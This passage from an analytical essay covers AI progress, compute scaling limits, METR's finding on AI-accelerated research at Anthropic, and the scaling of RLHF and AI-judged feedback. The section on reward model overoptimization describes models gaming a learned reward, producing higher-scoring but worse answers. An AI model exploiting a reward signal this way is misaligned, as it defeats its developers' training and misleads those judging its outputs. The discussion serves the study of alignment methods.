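The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist gives a more sceptical explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on the ordinary capability index became roughly twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up about twofold once, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because they weren't good enough in 2024.

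This explanation fits much of what METR found. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and it lists an unusually slow earlier period at Anthropic among the reasons its estimate may be too high. If Anthropic moved compute from less productive uses into reinforcement learning, its models could have improved faster even if its total compute kept growing at the same rate. But METR saw internal records of both pretraining and reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the present acceleration to AI, so outsiders can't dismiss that conclusion based on the public index alone.

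### What the finding says about compute

Outsiders had wondered whether a surge in compute had caused Anthropic's progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected that larger or better pretraining explained much of the improvement in Mythos. He guessed that training the model took about 10²⁷ FLOP, though that would have been close to the industry's long-run trend.

METR says it is confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration. The full statement, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, is narrower than some headlines suggested. It rules out only a change in the growth rate of compute as the cause. Training compute may have kept growing at its old rate and contributed as much each year as before.

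A rough calculation shows what this would imply for methods. Suppose that Anthropic's physical compute grew fivefold a year and its algorithmic efficiency threefold before October 2025, and that scores on the index rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If only efficiency then sped up, the required rates are:

| Speed-up on the index | Growth in effective compute per year | Efficiency gain per year |
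|---|---|---|
| None | 15-fold | 3-fold |
| 1.4 times | 44-fold | 9-fold |
| 1.9 times | 172-fold | 34-fold |
| 2.8 times | 1,960-fold | 390-fold |

In the third row, compute's contribution in points is unchanged, so methods have to improve 3.2 times as fast on a logarithmic scale to make total progress 1.9 times as fast. Compute's share of progress falls from 59 to 31 per cent. METR makes a similar point at the start of its report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. METR had expected that a marked acceleration would need a notable increase in other inputs, because returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute.

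These numbers are only illustrative, because Anthropic's actual starting rates are secret. The steep rise down the last column is a reason to doubt that the index tracks effective compute so closely. The AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning may raise scores more than it raises general ability. Benchmark trends may also exaggerate progress on real work, as Naam argues, and METR is unsure how far its finding extends beyond well-specified tasks.

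### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, which is a smaller share of total progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and 80 per cent of that is 0.72. Without AI's help, the pace would be about 1.18. AI's contribution is therefore 0.72 out of 1.9, or about 38 per cent of the progress Anthropic now makes.

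The evidence for the 80 per cent is mostly judgement. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Researchers may do their own tasks 12 times faster but still have to wait for the same training runs. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much AI had contributed. Brinsa reports that one researcher described trying far more ideas, each of which would previously have taken a day or two to program, while another said hiring was probably the largest cause of the speed-up.

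Anthropic had said in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Anthropic thought at the time that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

AI's contribution also depends on compute. The agents that write code and run experiments use inference compute, and the experiments themselves use additional compute. METR's finding is about the scaling of training compute, so it does not show that Anthropic has learned to progress with less compute overall. A company that gets better training methods by spending heavily on agents has changed where in the process it uses compute. METR saw records of Anthropic's spending on agents, but outsiders can't calculate the return without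 those figures.

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI attributed the sharp fall in his company's pretraining loss in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration as of October 2026 to AI, after giving other causes a large role in late 2025. Both could be right, because they explain different things. Pachocki was discussing the loss of base models, at a company that seems to have spent two years struggling to train larger ones, while METR was discussing benchmark scores, which also depend on post-training. Pachocki also gives compute a direct part in OpenAI's improvement, whereas METR's account rules it out as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up.

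### The case that scale matters less

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who used to lead the research lab at the AI company Cohere, thinks the field gives compute too much credit. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Recent small models often beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Engineers can remove many of a large network's parameters after training with little effect, which suggests the network used them inefficiently. Better data, post-training and extra inference compute can all improve a model without a larger pretraining run.

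One of Hooker's examples is Llama 3 8B, a 2024 Meta model that outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 22 times as many parameters. The gap in training compute was smaller, because Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, so Llama used about a fifth of the compute.

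That is still a large saving, and Hooker is right that scale alone is a poor predictor when methods are changing. But a small new model beating a large old one shows only that methods have improved. Showing that scale matters less would require comparing small and large models trained with the same new methods. Zhang and colleagues' data on thousands of models come closer to such a test, and the results vary by task. Small models nearly caught up with large ones in competition maths but stayed well behind on MMLU-Pro.

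### Will cheap models catch up?

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson of MIT argue that diminishing returns to compute will let models with limited budgets approach the performance of the best, even if the richest developers keep increasing their spending much faster than anyone else.

They argue from the scaling law, which includes an irreducible loss that no developer can get below. A rich developer's lead therefore can't exceed the poor developer's reducible loss. As methods improve, that reducible loss shrinks, and so does the largest possible lead.

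Suppose the poor developer's model has a reducible loss of 0.16 and the rich developer uses 100 times as much compute. At the corrected Chinchilla exponent, the rich developer's reducible loss is 0.07, a lead of 0.09. If efficiency then triples every year for both while their budgets stay fixed, their losses after ten years are about 0.023 and 0.010. The lead has fallen to 0.013, and even with unlimited compute the rich developer could not lead by more than 0.023.

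The argument is sound for loss, but small differences in loss may still matter a lot. In this example, the poor developer's reducible loss is 2.3 times the rich developer's at both the start and the end. If errors on a long task fall in proportion to reducible loss, the rich developer's model can complete tasks about 2.3 times as long throughout. If the rich developer also multiplies its compute by five every year, its model can complete tasks about 40 times as long by the tenth year, even though the gap in loss never exceeds 0.16.

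The MIT model also assumes that all developers' models learn to predict text from the same fixed source. With reinforcement learning, a developer with more compute can create new problems and train on new attempts, so that developer may not be approaching the same limit as the others. Methods that work better at larger scale weaken the argument further, because a developer with a small fixed budget would gain less than threefold a year from them.

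Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer a partial test. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, it used its capability index to estimate an average lag of about three months. The two estimates use different measures, so they don't establish that the lag shortened, but three months is a small lag.

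Open models can stay a short time behind the frontier without catching up. If they always reach the frontier's current level three months later, the gap in index points narrows only when the frontier slows down. At 12 points a year, a three-month lag is a gap of 3 points, and if the frontier improved twice as fast, the same lag would be a gap of 6.

Open-weight models are also imperfect examples of meek models. Large companies train many of the best ones, with budgets far beyond a university's. Some are trained on the outputs of closed frontier models, so they depend on someone else continuing to pay for frontier development. The published lag also compares only released models. As the forecaster Peter Wildeford stresses in a comment quoted by thezvi, AI companies have internal models more powerful than their public ones, so the real lag between open models and the frontier is longer than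 the published one.

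## How long can compute keep growing, and what if it slows?

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year for more than a decade, while the world's stock of AI chips and the typical AI company's revenue have grown only a little over threefold a year. The biggest training runs therefore use a growing share of both, which can't go on indefinitely. In 2025 OpenAI was planning for slower growth from about 2028. How much a slowdown would hurt depends largely on whether researchers can make up for the lost compute with better ideas, or need that compute to test those ideas.

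### Growth rates that don't match

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, collects the main estimates, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models, since 2010 | 4- to 5-fold |
| Total capacity of the world's AI chips | 3.3-fold |
| Revenue of AI companies, with outliers such as Anthropic | About 3-fold |
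| Staff of frontier companies, 2023 to 2025 | 2- to 3-fold |

Epoch published the first figure in 2024, so we can now check it as a forecast. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Three years of growth at Epoch's rate would bring a training run to between 1.3 × 10²⁷ and 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by spring 2026. Ryan Greenblatt's guess for Claude Mythos, about 10²⁷, is slightly below that range.

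We can do little better than guess how much training compute recent closed models used, because the companies don't publish it. Data for models since 2024 are scarce, and there seems to be no firm public estimate for any closed frontier model of 2026. Jared Kaplan has said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so even if the largest runs are near the earlier growth trend, Anthropic's typical new model is far below it.

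### Electricity

Power use depends on how many chips run at once. xAI used 200,000 GPUs for Grok 4 in 2025. If each draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the cluster needs 300 megawatts, or about a third of the output of a large nuclear reactor. If compute then grows fivefold a year and operations per watt grow 1.4-fold, the power needed would grow 3.6-fold a year. It would reach 1.1 gigawatts after one year, 3.8 after two and 14 after three.

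Developers have some ways around limits on power. Training for twice as long halves the power needed, but the model is finished later, and a company can't keep doubling the length of its runs. Splitting a run between several sites reduces the load on each local grid, but the sites then have to exchange data over long distances.

Local opposition also holds back construction. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which cites The Economist. Cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. These figures probably overstate the lost capacity, since a developer turned away by one town may build in another, but the delay still matters to a company trying to triple its capacity every year.

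### Chips and memory

If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold, the share of the stock needed for each run rises by half every year. Suppose that five companies each devote 2 per cent of the world's AI chips to their largest run. After five and a half years, each would need 20 per cent, and together they would need every chip, leaving none for experiments or customers. At the lower estimate of fourfold growth, this would take 12 years.

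A shortage of parts could slow growth in the stock of AI chips. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough to keep it busy, and only a few companies make that memory. If a chipmaker doubles its output of processors but can buy only 50% more memory, it won't have enough memory for all of them.

Companies can run short of compute long before that if demand jumps. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81 times. He thought this unlikely to last because there wasn't enough compute to serve so many new customers. A shortage of chips was thus already limiting sales in early 2026, at least for the fastest-growing company, and chips used to serve customers aren't available to train the next model.

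### Money

A developer can pay for its next generation of models out of income only if the present generation earns at least g × K after the cost of serving customers, where K is the cost of developing the present generation and g is the factor by which that cost rises for the next.

If compute grows fivefold a year and each FLOP becomes 30 per cent cheaper annually, the cost of a training run rises 3.5-fold a year, so g is 3.5 for a company that replaces its models every year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives $500 million as the cost of a run for a frontier model today. At that growth rate, a run would cost about $260 billion in five years and $39 trillion in nine, which is more than the United States now produces in a year. Some economists call this limit "running out of GDP". Companies also spend heavily on experiments, so the full cost of a generation of models is higher.

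With revenue tripling each year and costs growing 3.5-fold, the share of costs that revenue covers would shrink by about 14 per cent a year. Revenue already falls well short of costs. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, outside investment finances most of the AI companies' spending, so their budgets depend on investors' expectations and could fall before revenue does.

OpenAI argues that growth in compute pays for itself, because more compute makes better models, better models bring in more revenue, and that revenue buys more compute. A participant in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, examined this claim using METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can do. The participant reasoned that if human labour has a constant hourly wage, a model that can do tasks twice as long is worth twice as much,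 so the improvement isn't worthwhile if the cost of compute more than doubles. The participant thought this valuation was too simple and asked whether better evidence existed.

Past data make the condition look easier to meet than it sounds. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found that the time horizon of OpenAI's models had grown at nearly the same rate as the company's research compute. Each doubling of task length therefore came with roughly a doubling of compute, but spending less than doubled because compute was getting cheaper. On the constant-wage assumption, value kept up with cost. These data don't show whether the value was higher than the cost to begin with, or how much of that value OpenAI could collect from its customers.

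Revenue has also grown much faster at some companies than the average suggests. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* put the growth of AI companies' revenue in early 2026 at about tenfold a year, the same rate it gave for time horizons and effective compute. It called the match "a bit suspicious" but said it might be a coincidence. Tenfold growth would easily meet the condition for as long as it lasted.

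Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth will slow because lead times are getting longer. Longer lead times make growth harder to finance. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year, a company that orders capacity two years ahead has to commit to spending 12 times its present budget. If larger sites take three years, the commitment rises to 43 times. Investors then have to decide before they know whether the models in between made any money.

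In September 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI forecast steeply rising spending to 2030 ("OpenAI's $350 billion computing cost problem"). Even so, Whitfill and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's compute would grow at close to its old rate until about 2028, then more slowly.

On this evidence, companies run short of chips first, since a chip shortage was already holding back sales in 2026. Limits on power and money look more likely to slow growth towards the end of the decade. But the three limits are hard to separate, because a company with enough money can pay more for scarce chips and build its own power plants.

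### A model of a slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues also estimated how much slower compute growth would delay progress. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

in which

- Y is the 50 per cent time horizon;
- C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A · C is effective compute;
- E is the compute that researchers use for experiments;
- β and λ are positive constants. A larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more.

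Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so efficiency settles at a growth rate λ/β times that of experimental compute. If F is a power law with exponent γ, and training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

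In this model, halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months. Compute contributes both by making the training run larger and by supporting the experiments that improve the methods.

The strongest assumption is in the second equation, where only experimental compute limits how fast methods improve, and the number of researchers, human or AI, has no effect. That rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this is open to dispute and that the model holds only until such a process begins. In a version that includes human researchers, if compute growth halved and the number of researchers kept growing at its usual rate, the growth of the time horizon would fall by about 45 per cent instead of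 50.

To check whether F is a power law, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training methods hardly vary. Ten times the training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. One common slope fitted both families well over roughly four orders of magnitude, but the line bent at the top. Part of the bend disappeared after they corrected for the larger Llama models having too little training text for their size. They don't regard the result as decisive, because they studied only two families and inferred most of the horizons from scores on other tests.

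With OpenAI's projected compute as the model's input, AI systems that succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend had continued. Systems that succeed at those tasks 80 per cent of the time would arrive seven years later than under the old trend.

A slowdown delays more demanding milestones by longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after it begins. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months for two years and every 14 months after that.

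| Doublings still needed | Arrival at the old pace | Arrival with the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 months | 21 months | None |
| 6 | 42 months | 60 months | 18 months |
| 10 | 70 months | 116 months | 46 months |

The projected delays are also sensitive to whether returns to training compute diminish. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed diminishing returns, which the data weakly supported, the projected delay in reaching a one-week time horizon rose from two years to seven.

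### What has happened since

A year later, the projected dates look much too late. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about three hours in August 2025. If time horizons doubled every seven months, they would reach a working week in autumn 2027, even with no slowdown in compute growth. GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached that length in 2026.

The faster pace is a problem for both the model and its dates. A seven-month doubling time means growth of about 3.3-fold a year. The recent rate has been about tenfold a year, which is 1.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, growth in research compute must also have sped up 1.9 times, to roughly tenfold a year. A single company could sustain that for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and OpenAI hasn't published the figures. But METR says that faster growth in training compute did not cause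 the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The ratio between the two growth rates has probably changed, although the newest time horizons are too uncertain to rely on heavily.

If something other than compute now drives part of the progress, a compute slowdown would delay progress less than the model implies. The milestones are also closer. A month of work is only about two doublings beyond a working week, which would take seven months at one doubling every 3.6 months, or 15 months at half that pace. A slowdown starting now would delay this milestone by well under a year, though it could still delay harder ones by many years.

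METR's own expectation was milder from the start. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced its time horizons, METR expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, with more investment in algorithms partly offsetting this. It also thought substantial automation of AI research was likely once time horizons reached tens of hours. They now have, and METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, so the second expectation has held up well. The first is still untested because there is no clear sign that compute growth has slowed.

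### Will progress slow in 2027?

In February 2026 Toby Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He gave his reasons in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*. He thought developers could still increase reinforcement learning compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute, and then tenfold again, because GPT-4.5 had shown that they could afford runs that large. A large batch of new chips was also on its way. After these increases, he expected scaling to matter substantially less, perhaps half as much as before.

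Ord also expected "a bit of slowdown" during 2026, but none appeared in METR's time horizons or Anthropic's scores. He had partly allowed for this, writing that time horizons might keep rising because developers were spending more on inference, a cost that time horizons don't include. He added that reinforcement learning mainly improves skills that a program can check and that companies care enough about to train, so benchmarks now exaggerate progress on everything else. These points are reasonable, but they make his forecast harder to test, since rising benchmark scores wouldn't be evidence against it.

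In its November report on Anthropic, by contrast, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, whether from algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. It warned that the lack of visible bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns creates a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But METR's understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it has no confidence in this conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to thezvi, so outsiders can't check it.

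METR had far better information than Ord, which is a good reason to trust it more about Anthropic in 2027. But its finding covers one company for one year, while Ord was writing about the whole industry with no end date. One fast-growing company can escape an industry-wide shortage by outbidding others for chips, and a slowdown that began in 2028 would be compatible with both views. If progress on tasks that are hard to check, measured at constant cost, hasn't slowed by the end of 2027, that will weaken Ord's forecast but not refute it.

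### Can ideas replace compute?

Suppose physical training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. A chip shortage then cuts the growth of physical compute to twofold a year. If algorithmic efficiency still grows threefold, effective compute grows sixfold a year, and progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, slows by about a third. If efficiency improves only in proportion to the growth of compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, it grows 1.6-fold a year and effective compute grows 3.2-fold, so progress slows by 57 per cent.

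Much of the disagreement is about how research labour and experimental compute combine. One estimate for OpenAI, which Whitfill and colleagues use in their version with researchers, gives labour a weight of 0.67 and compute 0.33. Ten times the labour with the same chips would then yield 10^0.67, or about 4.7, times the research effort. At the other extreme, every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, so extra labour adds nothing without more compute. A company with plenty of AI researchers and few new chips would speed up in the first case but not in the second. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure which case is closer to the truth, using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

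*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks what it would take for progress to speed up with no growth in compute or in human labour. Better methods produce a more capable model, which helps researchers find still better methods. Progress accelerates if each trip round this loop brings a larger proportional gain than the last. The paper estimates the loop in three parts:

- Ten times the algorithmic efficiency adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This comes from the measured effect of extra training compute, on the assumption that efficiency and compute are interchangeable.
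- Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so ten times the effort should eventually bring ten times the efficiency.
- For the loop to sustain itself, those 15 points therefore have to raise research effort about tenfold, or by roughly 15 per cent a point.

The authors compare this threshold with the productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Staff later said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold, and the authors think the fourfold figure is too high. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining but that the effect of each point is probably growing.

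This conclusion is sensitive to the assumed growth rates. The paper also cites a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year when post-training is included. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the reported 9 per cent would exceed it. If research effort has instead been growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the threshold rises to about 23 per cent. Research effort may well have grown that fast lately, because OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

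The self-reports have also risen, reaching 12-fold for Anthropic's newest internal model in October. If that model scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain is 13 per cent per point, close to the paper's threshold. But METR gives these reports little weight.

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it, because AI helps with some parts of the work much more than with others. Suppose a training run uses half its compute on a process that AI can improve and half on one that it can't. Making the first process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute to 55 per cent of what it was, a 1.8-fold gain, and improving that process further could never raise the gain above twofold. Some methods also have a natural limit. If the programs that run on the chips already use half of the hardware's capacity, improving them can at most double the speed.

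Some direct evidence suggests that AI agents run out of useful ideas even when experiments need little compute. In the public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, an agent that METR tested found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while spending on human labour kept bringing gains. A training run in this contest takes only minutes, so the agent probably didn't stall for lack of compute. The result comes from a single run on one problem, and newer models may do better.

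Anthropic's acceleration is the best counterevidence, since it happened without faster growth in training compute. But it doesn't show what would happen if compute growth slowed, especially if some of the new methods work only at large scale.

An AI company could test directly whether extra researchers can make up for limited compute by giving randomly chosen research teams different amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests this experiment but notes that it would be expensive, and proposes replacing human labour with AI labour to reduce the cost. A survey would be cheaper still. It could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If most said that extra researchers would help little without extra compute, that would suggest a shortage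 of chips would slow the search for better methods as well as training runs.

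## How does learning from feedback scale?

Programs cannot check many of the qualities people want in an AI model's answers, such as helpfulness, honesty and tact. Developers train for these qualities through feedback-based alignment, in which people or AI systems judge a model's outputs and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. More compute and data improve this training, but most of the measured gains shrink quickly. Neither can correct mistakes that the judges make consistently.

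### From comparisons to a trained model

OpenAI used human feedback to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. For 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which is a language model that outputs a score instead of text.
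3. The model answered another set of 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. No person judged these answers.

The reward model learns from pairs, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 of them. It turns the scores of two answers, r_A and r_B, into a probability that a person would prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

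If the two scores are equal, the probability that a person chooses A is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A scores one point higher and to 95 per cent if A scores three points higher. Training raises the probabilities the reward model assigns to the choices people made, much as pretraining raises the probabilities of the correct next tokens.

In the third step, a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Reinforcement learning maximises

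r − w · log(p / p₀)

where r is the reward model's score for an answer, p is the probability that the model now gives to that answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning, and w sets the strength of the penalty. If w is 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.3 points. Averaged over the model's answers, log(p/p₀) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from where it started.

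People are slow and expensive judges, so developers often use an AI model instead. They write principles, such as "choose the answer that is less likely to help someone commit a crime", and ask the AI judge which of two answers follows them better. Its choices replace the human rankings, and the rest of the process can stay the same. Anthropic introduced a version of this, called Constitutional AI, in 2022. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes some newer systems in which the judge first writes its own principles for the question and then uses them to criticise the answers. It can do this several times and combine the results by voting. With AI judges, developers can get more feedback by using more compute, but the quality of that feedback is limited by the principles and by how well the judge applies them.

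### The first gains were cheap

OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time. For the large InstructGPT model, imitation took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute and reinforcement learning took 60 (a petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day). Together, the two stages added less than 2 per cent to the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that aligning existing models was then a better use of resources than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks.

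That comparison measures the return on the first 2 per cent, so it can't be used to predict the return on the next 2 per cent. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, and it often failed to treat a request as something to carry out. Adding a few well-chosen examples to GPT-3's prompt, without any further training, cut InstructGPT's share of wins against it from 85 to 71 per cent. Part of the gain therefore came from getting the model to use abilities it already had, and a developer can get that part only once.

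The training also lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, an effect researchers call an alignment tax. Mixing some ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning reversed much of the decline.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model only approximates its judges' preferences. A model trained hard enough against it will find answers that score well but that people don't like. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called overoptimization.

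Measuring how learning from feedback scales would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised a language model to score well on one of the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold model.

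They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, true quality follows

- R = d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n;
- R = d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning.

R is the gain in the gold model's score, α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Each method has its own α and β. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β).

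Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gain then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. A better reward model might have a β of 0.20.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in true quality, β = 0.25 | Gain in true quality, β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 | 1.22 |

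With the first reward model, choosing from 10,000 answers takes a thousand times as much compute as choosing from ten and gives slightly worse results. With the second, results peak at about 1,400 answers, a quarter higher than the peak with the first.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. In that formula, α and β changed roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every reward model, and only β fell with size. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β · d. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to 6.4 and raises the gain there from 1.8 to 2.2. A larger reward model therefore did little for early progress but let training go further before quality fell.

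The two coefficients probably reflect different kinds of error. Some answers score highly because the reward model overrates them. If these errors are random and vary as much as true quality does, true quality rises only half as much as the score, but it never falls. The fall in quality probably comes from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may give very high scores to absurdly long ones.

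In these experiments, penalizing the model for moving away from the starting model worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, quality was no better with the penalty than without it. The team warned that this result could depend on their settings.

The problem persists when developers drop the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, as some newer methods do. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

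One of Gao's examples shows the limits of using a model as the standard of truth. A language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, and a reward model scored its answers. Among ten answers, "A sponge" scored highest. Among 100, the top answer was a confused one about a tornado, which the gold model rated much lower. Among 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, which the gold model rated above the sponge.

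### How much do more comparisons buy?

More human or AI judgements also make a reward model harder to exploit, but very small datasets are almost useless. Below about 2,000 comparisons, Gao's reward models did little better than chance, whatever their size. More compute could not make up for the shortage of judgements at this small scale. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and the average loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons took the same amount of training as those four passes but reduced the loss to 0.655. In pretraining, by contrast, up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as fresh text.

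Gao's team found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model of selection. Draw answers at random from a bell curve of quality, and the best of ten will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 will be 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 will be 3.2 above. Comparisons tell a developer which answers are good, but only among answers like those that somebody has compared. The gain in quality therefore cannot exceed

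σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever is smaller, K or the logarithm, sets the limit.

If p is 1 and K is large, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37 per cent. A further tenfold increase would raise it by about another 8 per cent. The formula also implies that K should grow with the logarithm of M, so ten times the comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. In best-of-n sampling, that means choosing from about ten times as many answers.

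The team tested the square-root-of-logarithm shape over that same range, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest reward model, that shape explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak quality, compared with 99.0 per cent for a plain logarithm and 57 per cent for a straight line. The data for that model aren't enough to distinguish the first two, although the square root fitted the larger models better. On either curve, returns diminish steeply. But all the labels came from a model, and the team selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model on the scores. The bell curve is also an assumption. If outstanding answers are more common than it implies, the returns to finding them would be higher.

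### Larger models and longer training

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of the whole process in *Does RLHF Scale?* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained more than 20 models with 9, 32 or about 200 billion parameters, using reward models trained on both human preferences and problems with known answers. The table gives the average score of a 9-billion-parameter model on five tests of maths, science, programming and general knowledge.

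| Training | Smaller reward model (9 billion) | Larger reward model (32 billion) |
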